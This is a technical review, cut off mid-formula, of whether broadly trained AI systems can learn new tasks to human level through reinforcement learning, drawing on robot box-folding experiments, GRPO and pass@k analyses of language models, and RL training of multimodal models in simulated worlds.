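# Can general-purpose AI systems learn new tasks to human level by reinforcement learning? The evidence from language models and robots

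## The question and the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer system on its own attempts at a task. The system acts, receives a score for how things turned out, and changes so that the actions behind good scores become more likely. A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train on broad data, such as web text, images or recordings of robots at work, and then use or adapt for many tasks. Developers now combine the two. They start from a foundation model and apply RL to make it better at particular things, from solving mathematics problems to folding laundry. Whether this amounts to a general ability to learn is an open question, and the claim at issue can be put in a sentence that a test could refute:

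*One broadly trained AI system can take up a task it does poorly, practise it with reward feedback, and come to succeed as often and as fast as people do.*

Researchers have known for years that RL can produce superhuman skill. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with random moves and the rules of the game, and within 24 hours played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. AlphaZero's training method was general, but the claim above requires the trained system itself to be general.

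### Two senses of "human level"

The sentence sets no limit on how much practice the system may have, and the amount matters a good deal. For example, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a two-armed robot to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and place it in a crate, with ten minutes allowed per box. After two rounds of practice, the robot managed the folding and the labelling about 90 percent of the time. Each round consisted of 600 attempts that the robot made alone and 360 in which a person could step in to correct it. The two rounds totalled 1,920 attempts, in addition to the demonstrations that people had recorded beforehand.

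A hypothetical new worker at the packing table might watch the fold once and work at full speed by the twentieth box. If the robot matches people's success rate and speed, it has reached *human-level performance*, however much training that took. It would still be far from *human-level learning*, which means reaching that performance with about as much practice and help as a person needs. A 90 percent success rate in ten minutes may not even meet the performance standard, since a practised packer presumably needs much less time.

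Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task should be distinguished from the ability to learn new ones. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a machine, because its makers can give it as much skill at a given task as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. That skill is weak evidence of how the system would cope with the next task. Chollet therefore proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

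*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gave an early measurement, from video games, of how much more practice RL needs than people do. It looked at a network that had learned 49 Atari games by RL, with about 924 hours of play on each, and compared it with a professional gamer who had about two hours on each. In Frostbite, where the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo, the network scored less than a tenth of what the gamer did. Later versions reached 83 and then 96 percent of the gamer's score, which is close to human level, but learning was still slow. The 83-percent version had reached only 46 percent after 231 hours of play, and after two hours it played almost at random. Two of the researchers watched a couple of minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the gamer after at most 20 minutes of practice.

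A reviewer of that paper objected that the comparison was unfair because the human had years of relevant experience and the network had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines meant to learn like people shouldn't either. Foundation models differ from that network because their broad training gives them something like prior experience. It seems reasonable to leave that training out of the count, as we do with the packing worker's childhood, provided that it did not already include the task, which is hard to check.

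Researchers must also choose how to count practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, compared with people who are also seeing the games for the first time. Reasoning between moves is not counted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of rival definitions of general intelligence, finds that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems trivially pass, while those based on learning efficiency can end up measuring an aptitude for one kind of puzzle. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some support to the second concern. It rebuilt five of the ARC-AGI-3 games as text and found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 29 steps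 per level, compared with 47 for people. The text versions were not exact copies, but the result suggests that a learner's measured efficiency depends partly on the format of the task.

### How the box-folding robot learns

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Pretraining* is the first and broadest round of adjustment. For π∗0.6, the model behind the box-folding robot, pretraining used images and text from the web and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks. The pretrained network serves as a *policy*, the rule that chooses the next action from what the system observes. The robot observes images from three cameras, the positions of its arms and grippers, and a written instruction. Its actions are commands to the joints and grippers, 50 per second.

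The developers then *fine-tune* the policy to fold boxes, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. They begin with *imitation learning*. People fold boxes by controlling the robot's arms from a distance (teleoperation), and training adjusts the weights until the policy's movements resemble the recorded ones. In the web post that accompanies its paper *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence explains why this is rarely enough. It's hard to get a robot to succeed every time this way, even though getting it to succeed half of the time is not. For example, if the gripper closes slightly to one side of a flap, the cardboard bends in a way that no demonstration contains. The policy hasn't learned how to handle this, so its next mistake is likely to be larger. Also, a policy trained only to imitate can at best be as good as the demonstrations.

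RL starts when the robot folds boxes by itself and is trained on the results. The *reward* is the score for an attempt. Amin and colleagues used a simple reward that subtracts one point for every time step and a large penalty if the attempt ends in failure. The fastest successful attempts therefore score highest. People judge whether each attempt succeeded.

A ten-minute attempt contains up to 30,000 commands, and a verdict on the finished box doesn't show which of them mattered. For instance, the robot sometimes picks up two flattened boxes that are stuck together, and this mistake may only become obvious when it tries to fold them. The developers therefore train a second network, the *value function*, to predict how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Here, that is roughly the number of steps left until the box is done. If the network is reasonably accurate, the number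 it predicts rises when the gripper lifts two boxes, well before the attempt fails.

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turned out than the value function predicted. Lifting two sheets at once has a negative advantage, and peeling them apart cleanly has a positive one. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, and the robot then returns to folding boxes with the updated policy. The data also include the corrections people make along the way, all of which Amin and colleagues treat as good actions.

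### Three ways of coping with a new task

Suppose a box arrives with a kind of lid that the robot has never closed. It could cope in three quite different ways.

One way to learn a task is through practice that updates the weights. It's slow, and in current robot systems it requires engineers and operators, but the change stays in the network after the session ends.

Another is adaptation within a session. The weights stay fixed, and the policy receives extra input, such as a demonstration of the new lid or a record of what it has just tried and how that went. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a literature review, describes this as using demonstrations and interaction to direct competence that the system already has. *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) gives several examples. ICRT takes recorded robot movements as its example of the new behaviour. RoboPrompt turns demonstrations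 into written descriptions of where objects are and how the gripper moves, and gives these to an off-the-shelf language model. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) warns that many of these systems need training beforehand to make use of such examples, even though their weights are fixed during use.

The robot might also close the lid on its first attempt by recombining skills it already has, such as pressing a flap down and sliding a tab into a slot. It would need an instruction but would not learn anything at the time. *π0.7* (2026), a report on a later robot model in the same series, describes this kind of recombination across a range of tasks.

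The boundaries between the three are not perfectly sharp. *RoboTTT* (2026) presents a robot policy in which a small set of "fast weights" changes during the session while the rest stay fixed, so a single video of a person doing the task can change the network itself. Still, evidence for one of the three is not evidence for the others. A robot that masters a lid after 2,000 attempts may be unable to use a demonstration it saw a minute ago. A robot that follows a demonstration well may be using skills it already had, and may lose the benefit once its context is cleared. Its success also doesn't show whether more practice would make it as dependable as a person. A robot that closes the lid on its first attempt shows how much its training covered, but not how it would handle a task outside that training. Failure at one doesn't imply failure at the others either, because a policy that does very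 badly on its first attempt might improve quickly with practice.

Experiments can help show whether a robot learned from a demonstration. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* recommends testing the same policy with a matching demonstration, a mismatched one and none. If the robot does equally well each time, it learned nothing from the demonstration. For systems that improve over repeated trials, the paper also recommends reporting results relative to the amount of robot interaction used, which is also necessary for comparing them with human learning.

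The claim examined here is mainly about practice. Adaptation within a session could also satisfy it if the system improves by trying, receiving a score and trying again, but recombination alone could not.

### Degrees of novelty

"New" covers a lot of ground. For the box-folding robot one might distinguish the following:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | A box of another size, or of stiffer cardboard |
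| Setting | The usual box on a lower, cluttered table in different light |
| Robot body (its "embodiment") | The usual job with another arm or gripper |
| Combination of known skills | Folding a box and then packing it with shirts the robot has also folded |
| Skill | Tying the box shut with string, when the policy has never tied anything |

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, give a much finer breakdown, with 22 kinds of change to a base task such as "put carrot on plate". They sort these by whether the change affects what the robot sees, what the instruction means, or what movements the task requires. A differently coloured plate affects only the image. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini affects all three, and going from "pick bottle" to "rotate bottle" requires a new movement. They deliberately leave out the reordering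 of steps in long tasks, so their taxonomy covers little about new combinations. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) does include them, in a coarser distinction between staying reliable at one task as the surroundings change and recombining learned skills to perform a different task.

The table is not a strict ranking of difficulty. A different gripper can hurt a policy's performance more than a new sequence of familiar steps. Whether something counts as new also depends on what was in the training data, which is difficult even for developers to establish when there are tens of thousands of hours of it. π0.7's developers acknowledge that it is hard to determine what is truly novel and that the model may be "remixing" behaviour from other situations, but they add that the difference may not matter much to a user who just wants the job done.

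Prior training on the task matters for this question. Physical Intelligence's overview of the pretraining data for π∗0.6 includes box building, and the developers added demonstrations of the task before practice began. So the 1,920 attempts are evidence that practice can make a robot much better at something it had already been taught, but not that it can pick up a new skill.

### Practice on a screen and practice with objects

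AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. A robot that takes ten minutes per box would need more than 800 years to make as many attempts. A developer can run many copies of a program in parallel and faster than real time. Adding robots also helps, but each one costs money, takes up floor space and can work only as fast as it can physically handle the cardboard.

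The tasks also differ in how easily the results can be checked. The rules of chess determine who won, and a computer can apply them easily. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models automate tasks well where they have enough background knowledge and the domain supplies an exact measure of correctness, as mathematics and programming often do. The cardboard-box task has no such measure, so Amin and colleagues had people rate each attempt on several aspects of quality and combined the ratings into a verdict. People also had to reset the scene between attempts, whereas a game only needs its starting position reloaded.

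Some tasks on a screen have these problems too. A program can't easily check whether an essay is good, and an agent can't take back a real email it has sent. Screen tasks therefore differ from physical tasks by degree, with chess at one extreme because a program can easily check the result and restart the game.

Exploration can also cause damage. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because losing a game does no harm. A robot that moved at random around an espresso machine would break things, and would probably never make a coffee by accident. Exploration in the π∗0.6 experiments therefore relied on small variations in what the policy already did and on people stepping in. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable when the policy's initial actions are already sensible, but one cannot assume that for a task that is new in the strongest sense.

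## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model

Like the box-folding robot, a pretrained language model already has some ability when it starts practicing. Its training text contained a great deal of mathematics, so if it answers the same mathematics problem many times, some of the answers may well be right. RL can make the right answers more common, but researchers dispute whether it can do more than that. If it can't, RL can bring a model to human level only on tasks the model already sometimes gets right.

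To investigate this, researchers can put the same problem to a model a thousand times before training and a thousand times afterwards, and compare.

### Learning from a group of answers

*RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that repeats four steps:

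1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight. Each consists of some reasoning and a final result.
2. The checker gives answer *i* a reward r_i, which is 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm works out the advantage of each answer by comparing its reward with those of the whole group: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the words in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the words in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

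The group's average serves the same purpose as the value function in the robot example. It estimates how well the model tends to do on this problem, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict that.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Rarer successes get more weight, so if only one answer were right, its advantage would be about +2.65. All the words in an answer share its advantage, so if a right answer contains a mistaken step that didn't affect the result, training makes that step more likely too.

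If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however close one of the answers came. The same happens when all eight are right, but then there is little left to learn. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem gets eight wrong answers about 85 percent of the time. If the chance is one in ten thousand, that figure rises to more than 99.9 percent. GRPO in this form needs some correct answers before it can improve the model, and the pretrained model has to produce them.

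### Counting success over many attempts

To find out which problems a model can solve at all, researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

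where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. For example, with eight answers of which two are right, there are 70 ways to choose four, and 15 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70, or about 79 percent. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

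A model can improve on this measure for small k and get worse for large k. For example, a base model (the model before RL) might have a 2 percent chance of solving each problem. After training, it might have an 80 percent chance on nine tenths of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 114 | 90% | 90% |
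| 256 | 99% | 90% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who asks a question only once. But the base model can solve every problem given enough tries, while the trained model can no longer solve a tenth of them however many tries it gets. The top row matters most for the claim about human-level performance, because that claim concerns how often a system succeeds. The bottom row is more relevant to whether RL gave the model new abilities.

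### The case that RL brings out existing skills

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR. Other groups had trained most of the models, so the result doesn't depend on one team's methods. For mathematics they used several versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (weights), and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six test sets ranged from grade-school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. For coding they used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For visual reasoning they trained a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on other mathematics problems with pictures.

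The trained models were ahead when each model had one attempt per problem (k = 1). Their lead shrank as k grew, and the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME, one trained model led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind as k increased. The trend was the same in coding and visual reasoning.

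Yue and colleagues also followed a single model as it trained. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
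| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell very little. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

The base model could already solve most of the problems that the trained model could. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once before training and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23. On about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not. For two problems, Yue and colleagues also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found them much like the answers that the base model was already most likely to write. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach,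 and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a related finding, that RLVR improved behaviour by changing the network's final outputs but did not change its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

The curves cross in most cases but not all. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on a standard test of 500 mathematics problems, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4 to 97.4 percent, against 96.2). The differences are tiny and the scores are close to the maximum, so this is weak evidence that RL extended the model's range, but it also doesn't fit a rule that RL always narrows it.

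Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's throughout. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, and that RLVR had not. But the comparison doesn't show whether R1 got those patterns from its pretraining or from the large-scale RL that DeepSeek used to train it.

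### What a high pass@k is worth

A model that gets a problem right once in a thousand tries could have been lucky. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Language models can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, even though they don't guess at random.

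To check whether right answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems on the grade-school test, and for 24 of them at least one right answer had sound reasoning behind it. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. On AIME, they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had sound reasoning for 5 of 6 problems (they left out an ambiguous seventh), and the trained model for 4 of 6. Both samples are small, especially the one from AIME. The coding results are more reassuring because a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and the curves crossed there as well. Luck probably accounts for some of the base models' success at large k but not for the overall pattern.

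A score of zero is also hard to interpret. A model with a 0.3 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts almost half the time. A researcher who sees only failures could easily conclude that the model cannot solve the problem, and then credit RL with a new ability when the model gets a right answer after training.

Even pass@1 can mislead, because it can count a correct answer as wrong when the model presents it in the wrong way. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted an answer if it appeared in any of the boxes that models use to mark their results. This raised the base model's scores on every test, so some of its apparent errors had been errors of presentation. Part of what a model gains from a short period of RLVR may therefore be learning to put its answer where it will be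 graded.

A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that, but someone asking a question whose answer nobody knows cannot. For that person, raising the success rate per attempt from 2 to 80 percent is a very large gain, whether or not it counts as a new skill.

### Evidence that RL can teach new skills

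Critics of Yang Yue and colleagues pointed to tasks on which base models do much worse. ProRL, a 2025 study, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by RL for much longer than usual. It reported that on some tasks the base model never found a right answer, no matter how often the researchers sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) point out that ProRL's gains came on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models were weak. The choice of tasks probably matters at least as much as the length of training, because in Yang Yue's experiment longer training on ordinary competition problems lowered pass@256.

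It is hard to know what a real model's pretraining already covered, so Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a new task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 small functions that transform a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, so "aabb" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts brackets around each character. The model has to predict the output without running any code. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies one function to the result of another, and so on.

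Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They first taught it what each of the 25 functions does by showing it the definitions, collecting its correct answers, and fine-tuning it on those answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember them. In the RL stage, they gave the model only function names and rewarded it for the right output. The RL problems combined functions from one part of the set, and the test problems combined functions from the other part.

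RL on single functions alone raised Level 1 accuracy to about 90 percent, but accuracy stayed below 25 percent on Level 2 and near zero on anything harder. When RL included Level 2 problems, accuracy rose from about 5 to 30 percent on Level 3 and from 1 to 15 percent on Level 4, although the model had not trained on problems that deep. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same Level 2 problems, it reached only 15 percent on Level 2 and at most 2.6 percent on Level 3.

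On Levels 1 and 2, where the base model did well given enough attempts, the pass@k gap between it and the trained model closed as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. At Level 5, the gap widened from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. If RL had only made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, the base model should have caught up when given a thousand attempts.

Some of the improvement carried over to Countdown, a different task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. None of the models compared had practised Countdown by RL. One that had learned the basics of Countdown by imitation solved 17 percent of the three-number problems. Adding RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, while adding RL that included combined functions raised it to 35 percent. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never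 learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. So the model could apply what it had learned about combining steps to a new task, but only if it already knew that task's basic steps.

How new this skill was is debatable. The model's pretraining text must have included plenty of code in which one function takes another's output. Before RL, more than half of its Level 3 mistakes came from ignoring the combination altogether, which the fine-tuning on single functions may have encouraged. RL might then have partly restored a skill from pretraining. But neither a thousand attempts nor imitation of correct Level 2 answers was enough to bring that skill out. After RL, the model no longer ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was to get one of the individual functions wrong. Yuan and colleagues count a systematic way of combining old skills as a new skill if it solves problems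 that were previously out of reach. By that definition, the experiment supports their claim, at least for a synthetic task. It doesn't show that RL can teach the individual functions from scratch, and Yuan and colleagues consider random exploration an inefficient way to find those functions.

### Controlling what the model has seen

Zhang and colleagues also controlled the pretraining. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems written as short stories, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They defined a problem's difficulty as the number of operations it requires, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of several difficulty ranges and measured pass@128. They counted an answer as correct only if all of its steps were correct too, which largely rules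 out lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent, both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. These gains disappeared when the practice problems were already familiar or much too hard. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence", and recommend choosing problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within many. As the model improves, harder problems enter this range and can be added to the practice set.

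The models also needed a little exposure to the subject matter before RL. In another experiment, pretraining included long problems set in one kind of story but only two-operation problems set in a second kind. RL then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data, RL didn't help with it. At 1 percent, the trained model could handle problems of that kind with up to 20 operations. The general method carried over to the new setting only if pretraining had included that setting's basic terms.

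Between pretraining and RL, developers often add a stage called *mid-training*, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the later practice problems. With the same total computing, mid-training followed by RL did 10.8 percent better on the hardest problems than RL alone. Using most of that computing for mid-training and a little for RL gave the highest pass@1 on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while problems well beyond it benefited from more RL. It is therefore difficult to credit RL alone for what a finished model can do, even when the gains appeared during RL.

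This experiment used very small models and only one type of problem, but it may explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Standard mathematics and coding tests cover material that is common in pretraining data, so RL can add little except reliability. ProRL and the study by Yuan and colleagues used tasks for which the base model had the component skills but rarely combined them successfully.

### How greater reliability can become a new ability

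*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a simple mathematical explanation of how practice on problems a model can already solve can enable it to solve ones it couldn't. The chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will complete the chain about once in 70,000 attempts, and a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly record no successes. If practice on short problems raises the model's accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it will complete the chain about 8 percent of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but any realistic test would show a new ability. On this account, eliciting old skills and acquiring new ones are partly the same process, described in the first case at the level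 of single steps and in the second at the level of the whole problem.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for why pass@256 so often falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 rounds on a standard set of about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, and argue that most of this training did nothing to improve pass@256. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100 percent, so further practice on it cannot raise that number. The practice instead concentrates the model on solutions it already favours, which can make it worse at other problems. On two of the harder tests, the last 15 rounds raised average pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

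Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, mostly early on, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the overall decline hid the gains. When they trained only on problems where none of the eight sampled answers was right, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. The model can learn from an all-wrong group here because their method gives wrong answers a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the group's average. Training therefore makes those answers less likely, leaving more probability for answers the model hasn't tried.

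They developed this into a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. It reached a pass@256 of 63.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 53.3 for the base model and 46.7 for GRPO. The test has 30 problems, so the gain over the base model is three problems. On the other three tests, the method roughly matched the base model's pass@256. These results are better evidence that RL need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve than that RL can greatly extend it. The method also has a lower pass@1 than GRPO on most of the tests.

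*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them, and its theoretical model predicts that the losses fall on those solved only rarely. With a limited number of samples, training can settle on a wrong approach before a rare correct one appears. Performance can't fall on problems that the base model never solves. The rarely solved problems are also the ones from which the model could learn the most through RL.

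### How much success RL needs to get started

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a rare action has to succeed before RL picks it up. They trained small language models on text games. For example, the player may have to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80 percent of the time, but in about one game in twenty the lock has changed and only the hammer works. If the key fails once, it could be bad luck, but after two failures it is better to try the hammer. The researchers wrote all the pretraining games, so they could control how often a model saw a player switch tools at the right moment.

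If the switch was common enough in pretraining, RL usually taught the model to use it well. If it appeared in at most one of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it, and RL made it rarer because the key kept earning rewards. Between these extremes, most runs learned to switch for either all nine kinds of obstacle or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some.

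The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch tools was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate the expected number from the base model before RL began. One run in ten learned the switch with about 10 such groups, half did with about 35, and nine in ten did with about 80. This explains why very large groups did badly. With a fixed budget of 102,400 attempts, groups of 256 cover only 400 problems, and the lock has changed in only about 20 of them. Even if the model found the hammer in every one of those, it would not reach the 35 successful groups needed for even odds. One run in ten learned the switch with groups of 256, compared with nine in ten with groups of 4 or 16.

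Runs could learn rare actions when given more attempts. For a switch that no run had learned on the original budget, the researchers tried four and eight times as many attempts, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted from the count. Showing the same problems several times also helped. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method, and the largest model had 85 million parameters, but the general result fits the earlier studies. If a base model shows a skill only once in a thousand attempts, the skill may look absent in a short training run and newly discovered in a long one.

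When the base model never succeeds, a larger budget helps little, so researchers have tried other ways to get a first success. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) mixed easier versions of a path-finding problem into the training set. The model learned those first and then began to solve a version that the base model could not. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models learned problems with an initial pass@k of zero once the reward gave fine-grained enough partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming runs in which models with 4 and 14 billion parameters made almost no progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. A researcher who stopped during the plateau would have concluded that RL could not teach the task. In one of these runs, performance later collapsed as training continued.

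All of these remedies require someone to choose easier problems or work out how to score partial solutions. That is feasible in mathematics and programming, where problems vary widely in difficulty. It may be harder for tasks that take many steps, such as games or computer use. However, Yue and colleagues suggest that the richer interaction in such tasks could also let models gain experience that was missing from their pretraining.

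### What is known about the largest models

Most of this evidence comes from small, open models. The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, Yuan and colleagues used one with 8 billion, and the models in the most tightly controlled experiments had 100 million or fewer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not hold for larger models or more varied training data. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RLVR on a larger scale could eventually enable a model to solve problems that its base model can't.

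Results from the leading commercial models can't show on their own what RL added. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That score measures the finished system, so it doesn't show whether pretraining, mid-training or RL made the result possible. To find out, someone with access to the model from before RL would have to give it the same problems many times and see how many it could already solve.

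## Learning unfamiliar visual and interactive tasks on screen

Developers can use RL to train multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, on tasks such as playing games and buying things online, but this is harder than training them to solve mathematics problems. A mathematics problem is over once the model has written its answer, while a game or an online purchase can take hundreds of actions, each of which changes what the model sees next.

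In many games the only reward comes from finishing a level. A player who acts at random rarely receives such a *sparse reward*. *ARC-AGI-3*'s designers calculated that random moves complete the first level of one of its puzzle games once in 355 attempts, and for most levels they wanted the chance to be below one in 10,000. Even on that first level, eight random attempts would all fail about 98 percent of the time, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. The model therefore has to begin with more sensible exploration.

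When a reward does arrive, the algorithm has to work out which of the many actions led to it (*credit assignment*). Errors in perception cause further trouble. A model that mistakes a locked door for an open one may plan its next twenty moves well and still fail, and the failure doesn't show whether the plan or the reading of the image was wrong.

Knowing a lot about games isn't enough to solve these problems. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes tests of ordinary Gemini models in ten virtual worlds, with tasks such as gathering wood or opening a menu. Even after considerable work on the prompts, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 percent of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 percent.

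### One episode, from screenshot to weight update

Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a multimodal model with 7 billion parameters, in simple simulated worlds. In one of them, OneRoom, the model has to walk to a red box in a bare 3D room. An episode runs like this:

1. The model receives an image of the room from its current position and a written instruction.
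2. It writes some reasoning and then a command, such as "turn_left 15".
3. A program reads the command, turns the viewpoint and returns a new image. The model responds to that image, and so on until it reaches the box or runs out of time.
4. The value function, here a small extra network attached to the model, makes a new estimate at each image.
5. The algorithm uses these estimates to work out the advantage of each command, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

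The advantage is based on how much the estimate changes from one image to the next:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, V(s_t) is the estimate before the command and V(s_{t+1}) is the estimate after it. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. Suppose the model turns left and the red box comes into view. There is no reward yet, but the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6. With γ = 0.99, δ is 0.594 − 0.4, or about +0.19. If the model then turns away and the estimate drops to 0.3, δ is about −0.30. Bredis and colleagues combine each δ with those of the following steps, so a command also gets credit for improvements that appear a few moves later.

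They update the weights with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a response, PPO takes the ratio ρ between its probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that played the episode. It then adjusts the weights to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

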